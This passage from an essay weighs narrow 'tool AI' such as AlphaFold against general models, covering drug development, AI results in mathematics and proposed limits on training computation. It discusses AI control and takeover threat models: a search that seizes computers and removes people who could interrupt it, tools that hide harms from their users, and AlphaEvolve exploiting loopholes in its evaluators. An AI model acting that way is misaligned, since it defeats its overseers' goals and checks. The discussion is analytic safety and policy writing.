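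Javorsky's clearest example of an incentive problem is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still can't get it. She blames the economics. Doctors use new antibiotics sparingly to prevent resistance, so companies earn little from them. A more intelligent system could discover ten more antibiotics without solving this problem. She wants governments to pay for large health data sets, reward companies for drugs that cure people, and replace mice with better models of human disease. She says 97 per cent of cures in mice fail in people, so better models could raise the success rate in trials.

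She makes a weaker argument that more intelligence wouldn't help much, on the grounds that medical knowledge has grown enormously while cancer deaths have hardly changed. But the US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, partly because fewer people smoke. And having more papers isn't the same as having more intelligence, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument shows. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with her about incentives, but argues in *F Cancer* that she underrates the need for better algorithms. He thinks beating cancer will also require AI that can reason much more deeply about chemistry and biology.

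Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar conclusion. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer and has had her ovaries removed because of it. Her former mentor Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to bring far faster medical progress. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026), she explains that a chess program can play itself any number of times, but nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and thinks scientists have yet to make full use of the systems they already have, including AlphaFold. But she doesn't expect a cure soon enough to justify the risks of rushing, and would rather wait.

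### Less to gain from superintelligence, and from tools

If Javorsky and Pierson are right, delaying superintelligence does less harm than supporters of superintelligence claim. In the 12-year example, a patient would wait only six months longer with a tool that made early research ten times faster than with a superintelligence that made it instant. This lowers *D*, the value lost with each year of delay in the earlier trade-off.

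The same limits apply to tools. However good AlphaFold's successors become, they can't save more than five of the 12 years unless they also improve trials or the choice of drugs. Transformer reports that no drug identified as an AI discovery had reached the market by August 2026. Even if tools can provide most of the benefits that superintelligence could, those benefits may be much smaller than Tegmark's audiences hope.

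Superintelligence would have a larger advantage if it could also shorten the other seven years. It might design trials that need fewer patients, run robotic laboratories that test drugs day and night, or predict which drugs will fail in people. Some of this would still need measurements that nobody has made. Narrow tools can also help with some of it, and Javorsky's list of promising uses includes predicting whether a drug will be toxic and finding cancers earlier.

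People could also shorten the seven years of trials and approval without more powerful AI. If reforms halved them, a drug that benefited from the tenfold tool would take four years instead of 7.5. That would save 3.5 years, compared with six months from making early research instant. Reforms can't safely remove all of that time, because patients have to live with a treatment for years before doctors know whether it keeps working.

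## Do general-purpose systems now do better science than narrow ones?

Scientists who use AlphaFold still have to choose the question, run the experiments and judge the results. A general agent might do much of that work too, and supporters of AGI expect most of the benefit to come from automating it.

In the comments under *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), a reader named Guy Raveh argued, much like Tegmark, that developers could speed up some kinds of AI and slow down others. He wrote that most of AI's scientific advances seemed to have come from biology systems like AlphaFold, which differ from the language models that worry people. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, disagreed. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs.

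Barnett argues that medicine depends on other industries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed large plants for liquefying helium. He predicts that better medical AI alone would likewise not cure cancer or reverse ageing. Agents that could do most jobs might build the necessary factories and supply chains as well as discover drugs.

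He also thinks nobody can separate the benefits of such agents from the danger, writing that "their utility is precisely what makes them risky". An agent that can run a laboratory without supervision can do many other things unsupervised. If Barnett is right, Aguirre's plan to remove the danger by leaving out one of the three properties would also remove much of the benefit.

The MRI example supports only part of this. It shows that a discovery depends on a wider economy to be useful, but people built the helium plants without AI. Agents might have built them sooner or more cheaply, and the main question is how much sooner.

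Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts more weight on research itself. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful general AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. This AI would do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who run them. Amodei accepts that growing cells and running trials take time. But he argues that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, sped up much of the work that followed, and that more intelligence would produce such discoveries more often. The estimate is his own guess, and his company sells general AI.

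### What the objection does to the cost of waiting

Barnett's essay gives two examples of the trade-off between delay and risk. He would accept a delay of one year that lowered the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a delay of ten years that lowered it by one. Both answers follow from the earlier formula, *r* × *L* > *n* × *D*, if *L* counts only the 8 billion people alive now and AGI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year:

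0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million, which is more than 1 × 60 million;

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million, which is less than 10 × 60 million.

The second answer depends on how much tools can do. If tools prevented nine tenths of those deaths during a ten-year delay, the delay would result in 60 million deaths instead of 600 million and would be worthwhile. Barnett's low opinion of AlphaFold therefore matters to the argument. He also opposes a delay because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that waiting would hardly reduce it.

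### From AlphaProof to general models in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to compare the two approaches, because narrow and general systems have tried the same kind of problem. In 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that Lean accepted. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

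A year later, several AI models solved five of the six problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. One was an experimental language model from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other software, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs and gave the model 35 points.

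The two contests had different problems, and the field had a year to improve between them, so the scores don't show that a narrow system with the same time and money would have done worse. Still, the language model needed no translator and no separate program for geometry.

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof tested AI on problems closer to research than olympiad problems, which have known answers. It gave AI developers a week to try ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own work. The mathematicians chose questions whose answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least two had been open for years before the organisers solved them. Together, the models solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI's model solved five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved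 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's staff supplied no proof strategies, but experts reviewed the output and asked the model to expand some answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

OpenAI had to withdraw an earlier claim. In October 2025, one of its vice-presidents announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found solutions that others had already published, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts.

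The 80-year-old problem in that headline is a stronger case. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and four points that form two equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this conjecture.

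An article on the website TensorFeed argues that the system found the proof because its knowledge was broad. The proof used ideas from number theory to answer a question in geometry, and a system trained on only one of the two would have had no basis for connecting them. This plausibly explains why general models do well, but it supports less generality than it seems to, because a system trained on all of mathematics could make the same connection without being able to negotiate a contract or break into a computer.

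### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In August, OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of its next model, Astra. Each result settled a problem that had been open for at least a decade, and the company put the computing cost at about $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. One result was the first example of a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that shufflings of finite sets cannot approximate. Scientific American reported that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Other mathematicians objected that OpenAI's announcement had overlooked the steady progress people had been making on the problem.

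The most famous claim followed on 8 September, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write it in Lean and check it.

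Lean checks the statement in its own file, which may differ from the one in the paper. If a paper claimed something about all whole numbers and the file proved it only for even ones, Lean would accept the file, but the paper's claim would remain unproved. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, found that for one estimate in OpenAI's paper, the Lean file contains a different proof of a weaker statement. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

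The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they allege that OpenAI gained access to their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing power to finish the work. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the result owes more to human mathematicians than the announcement suggested.

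On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The 372 problems are about 9 per cent of that total, though the model may have solved others that OpenAI thought too minor to publish.

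OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A mistaken plus or minus sign invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. These small numbers don't establish an error rate, because mathematicians have yet to study most of the manuscripts.

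By late November, Lean files covered about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he worries about serious errors in those that no computer has checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell what kinds of problem are beyond it.

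Readers disagree about how useful the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said their release began a new era. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A correct proof settles a question, but experts learn little from it if they can't follow it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, by contrast, discovered a symmetry they could use by studying FunSearch's short program for cap sets.

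On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain hard problems. Another concerns the behaviour of waves. The third is a 1,147-page proof about the theory behind particle physics, which bears on another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI has given that proof to five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that outside experts will get the academic credit for explaining the results.

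### A general model can still be a tool

Despite these doubts, general models now produce a wider range of mathematics than any narrow system has. AlphaEvolve works only on problems where an evaluator can score its solutions, while a language model can also try to prove a theorem. This range is strong evidence against a future that relies only on systems as narrow as AlphaFold.

A model that returns a proof when asked is weaker evidence against tool AI, because it is close to the "oracles" that Aguirre accepts. Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT this way in October 2025 to try to prove that a well-known method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on an answer. The question had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT kept giving him false proofs, but parts of them were correct. Ryu directed the work, checked each attempt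 and put the correct steps into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

OpenAI's later work involves more autonomy. A model that works on a proof for 88 hours has to decide which approaches to try and when to drop them. It may also be choosing problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the October questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, general models have begun to choose research questions, which supporters of tool AI would leave to people.

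However, mathematicians think people are still better at planning many steps ahead. Terence Tao told Quanta that current models are like jumping robots, which can clear a wall too high for a person but can't plan a route up a mountain. He said this before the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the comparison may no longer hold.

### Biology and open-ended research

Mathematics suits general models because a proof needs no laboratory. There is much less evidence from biology, where Amodei expects the largest gains. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have added something, but if it started with the group's findings, the case doesn't show that it could have made the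 discovery without them.

The same problem arose when Google's AI co-scientist proposed hypotheses that biologists had already reached. A fairer test would give a model an unanswered question and check its answer by experiment. Deneke and colleagues' study of fertilisation tested AlphaFold this way, on a question that people chose.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on work without a ready-made score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with an OpenAI model produced a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and newer models may do better. But the agents were working on software, which they can test without a laboratory, so open-ended biology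 would probably be harder for them.

### Protein structures and weather

Specialised systems still lead in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, the fields of AlphaFold and GraphCast. The Chinese team that came first in several categories at CASP17 combined several structure-prediction programs, and DeepMind's cyclone network was one of the best models of the 2025 hurricane season. A language model has no obvious advantage at these tasks. GraphCast works from hundreds of millions of numbers, and text about the weather contains little of that information.

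A general agent doesn't need to be good at such jobs, because it can use the specialised system. In the search for the missing sperm protein, for example, an agent could have done the biologists' part of the computer work by sending the candidates to AlphaFold-Multimer and picking out Tmem81 from the scores.

This weakens the contrast that Raveh and Barnett draw between narrow and general systems. The agent would contribute by saving people time in setting up the search and reading the results. The researchers would still have needed months of laboratory work, so on a project like that, a biologist with AlphaFold might finish almost as soon as an agent with AlphaFold. The agent would have a larger advantage if it could run thousands of such searches on questions no biologist has time for.

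Companies are building systems of this kind. In 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery. DeepMind is developing Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

### Why DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. The company had moved most of the original authors to other projects, and nearly a quarter of those who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told the newspaper that the company had focused for nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved".

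John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in June that he was going to Anthropic. His colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel are joining him. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that Jumper spent his last months at Google on AI coding tools, where the company was trying to catch up with its rivals. He has not said what he will do at Anthropic.

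Outside scientists reacted more calmly than the press to the breakup of the AlphaFold team. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph quotes John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, who called the decision "not surprising". He said DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded, and then it succeeded. Other groups have already reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold, and its database and prediction server remain available. A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the staff had moved more than a year earlier.

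Moult also listed problems that remain, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works and how other molecules will then bind to it. Structural biology therefore still has work for specialised AI, though DeepMind's decision means that other groups will have to do more of it.

### Better science or better business?

The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* offers two interpretations of the breakup. AlphaFold may have done its job and freed its creators for other work, or the laboratory best known for deep science may have joined everyone else in the language-model race. The important question for the tool argument is whether companies are moving to general models because those models do better science or because they make more money.

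Results in mathematics support the scientific explanation. AlphaProof was a serious attempt at a specialised system, but general models passed its olympiad score within a year and then moved on to open research problems. DeepMind, which knows more about narrow scientific AI than any other company, now expects more from systems built on Gemini than from narrow ones.

But the people who chose general methods had other reasons too. Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, told Scientific American that the company wanted methods that work beyond mathematics (Wei) and that everything in the project also had to help build AGI and better products (Hsu). OpenAI therefore never tested how far the same effort would have taken a system that does only mathematics. Jumper's move to coding tools also fits the commercial explanation, since coding is a large market and the protein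 structures were in a free public database. As Engadget notes, Google is putting more and more of its resources into Gemini.

The departures are weak evidence for either explanation. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI within days of Jumper's announcement, so Google was losing people from its general models as well. And DeepMind moved some of AlphaFold's creators to other specialised scientific work, either on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics or at Isomorphic Labs.

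The two explanations also overlap, because commercial demand makes general models cheap for scientists. Programmers and businesses pay most of the cost of developing a model like Astra, and a mathematician can then use it for the price of the computing. Anyone building a specialised system for an obscure branch of mathematics would have to raise all of the money for it. General models could therefore become the usual choice in many sciences even where a specialised system would work better.

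Governments and charities could change this by paying for specialised systems, as they already pay for the Protein Data Bank. The computing need not be expensive, since AlphaFold 2 took only a modest amount to train. Replacing the general models that mathematicians now use would be much harder, because no one has shown that a specialised system can do the same work.

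## Would narrow tools stay narrow and controllable?

Public money could sustain specialised systems, but the argument for tool AI also depends on its fourth premise, that such systems stay under human control. People were disputing that premise long before AlphaFold, but they had a far more general tool in mind, so their arguments apply only partly to the six systems.

### Karnofsky's example of Google Maps

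In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute, a charity concerned about dangerous AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of his objections was that its staff assumed an AGI would be an agent. He suggested a different model, Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can then take, change or ignore that route.

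Karnofsky described both agents and tools as programs with two steps. The program first uses its data to calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the action, its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the code that acts. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive its user, because it would not be trying to bring anything about.

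He thought that even an AGI could work this way, and he answered several objections in advance. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it, and one that improved its own code could stop after a fixed number of rounds. Some people might still build agents to gain power over their rivals, and he thought security measures should be used to stop them. Aguirre makes a similar case for enforcement.

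The replies mostly concerned what happens when a person reads the tool's answer. *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that, when asked how to prevent human suffering, offers one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would reject the first plan, but a plan with a hidden harm is harder to reject. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong's point that the tool's summary might leave out the harm. Branwen adds that people check less carefully as they come to trust a tool.

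Branwen also quotes a worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If programmers specify only what counts as success and leave the software to find a way to achieve it, a powerful enough search might find a way they would never have accepted, such as acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt. The harm could then happen during the search, before a person saw any answer.

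AlphaEvolve is a small test of this, because it sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluators. Bostrom was therefore right that a search can satisfy the formal goal in ways nobody intended. But these exploits only produced bad answers to mathematical problems, and nothing in the published work suggests that AlphaEvolve tried to acquire resources. AlphaFold gives even less cause for worry, since it doesn't plan.

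### Would agents win on speed?

Branwen expected agents to displace tools, partly for economic reasons. Requiring a person to approve every decision slows the process. If human approval takes half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of trading. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly lost because of their human members' mistakes. Customers also want results more than advice. A driver who uses Google Maps wants to reach the destination, and would be happy not to drive at all.

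This argument has little force for AlphaFold, because testing a prediction takes longer than getting human approval. The experiment can take months, so a version of AlphaFold that acted on its own predictions would save little time unless it also had a faster laboratory. Hurricane forecasting is more like chess, because if DeepMind's model keeps improving, forecasters may eventually make its forecasts worse by correcting them. In 2025 the official forecasts were more accurate than the model's at some ranges and less accurate at others. Removing the forecasters would make errors harder to catch, but the model would still only produce forecasts.

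Google's engineers approved AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula once, and the formula now ranks machines for each job without human approval. But the formula can do nothing else, which keeps its autonomy within the kind of limit that Aguirre requires.

Branwen doubts that even Google Maps is a pure tool. Its directions change the traffic, and Google can use the results to adjust the service so that people use it more. Over time, this process could end up steering drivers in ways nobody planned. AlphaFold and GraphCast can't influence their subjects like this, because their predictions don't change a protein's shape or the weather.

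### Would agents learn better?

Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games lacked. Branwen adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

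GNoME and AlphaDev support the first part, since both improved by learning from the results of their own searches. But GNoME could search only among candidate crystals, and AlphaDev only among processor instructions.

Branwen uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's selecting which parts of its input to focus on, which AlphaFold 2 also does. If this counts as agency, then agency clearly helps a system learn, but it isn't the kind people fear. A program can select its own training examples without being able to affect anything outside the computer.

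The argument is stronger where new data must come from the physical world. The A-Lab chose which recipe to try next, and a drug company might learn faster from a system that planned and ran its own experiments. In such fields, developers could feel pressure to give their systems real autonomy in order to get better data. This pressure did not apply to AlphaFold 2, because biologists had already collected the data.

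### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that general abilities could come from a large collection of services, each with a limited task, instead of from a single agent. One service might translate, another might design machines, and others would develop new services as people needed them. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would themselves be agents. Drexler thought that a general agent would then add little, and that competition would give companies little reason to hand their strategic decisions to AI.

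Drexler did not think this would make AI safe. People could use the services to build dangerous agents or to harm others, and several connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it. He wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents".

The six systems fit Drexler's picture well. Each provides a limited service, which in AlphaEvolve's case is improving other services. But he expected broad ability to come mainly from combining specialised parts, whereas companies got much of it from single language models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions. This made general agents easier to build than he had expected.

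AlphaFold has gained millions of users and can now handle more kinds of molecule, but it has not become more autonomous. Systems built on language models have, and quickly: in 2023 FunSearch's model could only rewrite one short function, but by 2026 the agents in *AgenticEvolve* were designing and running their own experiments.

The difference comes largely from what the systems produce. A language model can write plans and computer commands, so a short program that runs those commands can turn it into an agent. AlphaFold produces protein coordinates, which a computer can't run as commands. In a later note, Branwen says the danger of tools starting to act like agents had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, proved so good at imitating agents.

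Users have not abandoned AlphaFold for more general systems, though use of general systems is catching up. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reported that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Acknowledgements are only a rough measure of use, since a scientist may acknowledge using a chatbot to correct grammar but forget to mention a structure database.

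### Could a rule tell them apart?

AlphaFold is easy to tell apart from AGI, but a law that allowed one and prohibited the other would also have to classify the systems in between, which are harder to distinguish. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre warns that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. He also notes that a narrow job can require broad knowledge. A self-driving car only has to drive, but driving safely enough requires a great deal of knowledge about how people and objects behave. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. A regulator would still have to test whether such limits worked.

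The computation used in training is much easier to measure. Aguirre proposes legal caps on computation for both training and running AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Only a few companies make these specialised chips, so this is more practical than inspecting every program.

AlphaFold would be far below any cap set near the level of today's leading models. AlphaFold 2 trained for about eleven days, or 950,000 seconds, on 128 processor cores. Each core can do at most about 6 × 10¹³ operations (additions or multiplications) a second, so the training run used no more than

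128 × 6 × 10¹³ × 950,000 ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations.

The same calculation for GraphCast gives about 2 × 10²². The true figures are probably less than half of these, because chips rarely run at full speed.

| System | Operations used in training |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| GraphCast | at most 2 × 10²² |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model | 6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
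| Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI | more than 10²⁶ |

The last three rows use estimates from Epoch AI. GNoME is harder to place because much of its work consisted of DFT calculations, which would not count toward a limit on AI training.

Aguirre says AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, which seems to exaggerate the gap unless he meant the first AlphaFold. If AlphaFold 2's chips ran at a third of full speed, his ratio would mean GPT-4 used more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations. But according to Epoch AI, the first model to exceed 10²⁶ was Grok-3, in February 2025. GPT-4 more likely used thousands or tens of thousands of times as much computation as AlphaFold 2, which is still a large enough gap to support Aguirre's main point.

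A fixed cap on training computation could eventually affect narrow models too, since some are much larger than AlphaFold. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models, which learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text, use about ten times as much training computation as specialised models of AlphaFold's type. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that the computation used to train biological models grew eight- to tenfold a year over about six years. If it grew eightfold a year, a successor to the protein language model xTrimoPGLM would pass 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half years. A later update found that growth had slowed after 2021, so this may not happen soon.

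Proposals to halt superintelligence development also try to leave room for narrow AI. "A Narrow Path", published in 2024, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years while allowing more limited systems. It would also forbid using AI to improve AI, which could rule out AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training even if AlphaEvolve remained legal. MIRI's draft international agreement would limit the scale of training and stop research towards AGI, while keeping current, safe applications available. AlphaEvolve would be harder to accommodate under either plan than AlphaFold, because it relies on the kind of general model that training limits are meant to restrict.

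### What a limit on computation would miss

The amount of computation is only a proxy for the properties that matter. A small language model connected to a bank account and a web browser can do things that a huge weather model can't. Distillation from larger models can also give a small model abilities that once required far more computation.

Computation used after training matters too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that the capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent activity as a year earlier. Aguirre's second cap would limit the computation used to run AI, but officials would have to keep lowering it to hold agent activity steady.

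Regulators would also need accurate figures from developers. Epoch AI labels its least certain estimates as reliable only to within a factor of 30. An estimate of 10²⁶ could mean anything from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, too wide a range for enforcing a cap. Aguirre wants developers to measure and report computation in a standard way.

He also proposes rules based on the three properties. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of weaker or more controllable systems would have some protection from this liability. The rules could discourage developers from building a dangerous agent that used little computation, but courts would have to decide which systems had all three properties, and liability works only if someone is still able to sue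 after the harm.

The United States briefly treated some narrow models as a concern at a thousandth of the training computation it set for general ones. Under an executive order of October 2023, developers had to report on their safety measures for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, which xTrimoPGLM exceeded sixfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

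Epoch AI found a gap in the rule. A general model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically learns from about ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even if its developer included all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, they would make up only a minority of the data, so the biological threshold would not apply. The model would also fall below the general threshold, so its developer would not have to report it, even if it were better at biology than a smaller model whose developer had to report.

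### Misuse without agency

People can misuse a tool that has no goals and works as its designers intended. Biological design tools, which propose or evaluate proteins and other molecules, can help researchers develop vaccines and drugs, but some could also help a skilled person cause harm. Keeping a human in charge doesn't prevent this, because the person in charge is the one misusing the tool.

A related concern is that general models could help people who lack such skills. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Specialised biological tools have fewer protections. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI surveyed more than 360 biological models and found that fewer than 3 per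 cent had any safeguard against misuse. Many of the others do jobs with little potential for harm, and the most capable models, including AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

The main safeguards developers use are leaving hazardous data out of the training set, testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, making it refuse certain requests, and restricting who may use it. DeepMind took a similar precaution when it left viral proteins out of its public database of structures.

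Refusals and access controls work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. But according to Epoch AI, the developers of most biological models let anyone download the code and weights. Aguirre warns that people can probably remove the built-in safety measures from a model they are free to modify, and he wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful systems this way. Such restrictions would also hinder science, because outside researchers need access to a model to test and improve it, as they did with AlphaFold 2.

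AlphaFold needs so little computation that a cap could easily exempt it, but this also makes systems like it easy to copy. A group with public data and a modest set of chips could train its own version without the original developer's safeguards, so controls on software aren't enough. Someone who wanted to use a harmful design would still have to physically make it, which gives laboratories and their suppliers another chance to intervene.

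Aguirre asks whether people can manage tools this powerful, and answers "a clear...maybe". He thinks good institutions could do it with the help of AI, but accepts that they might fail. Comparing tool AI with a chainsaw, he also concedes that being more of a tool does not make a system "inherently safe", and that its users still have to prevent the harm it can do.
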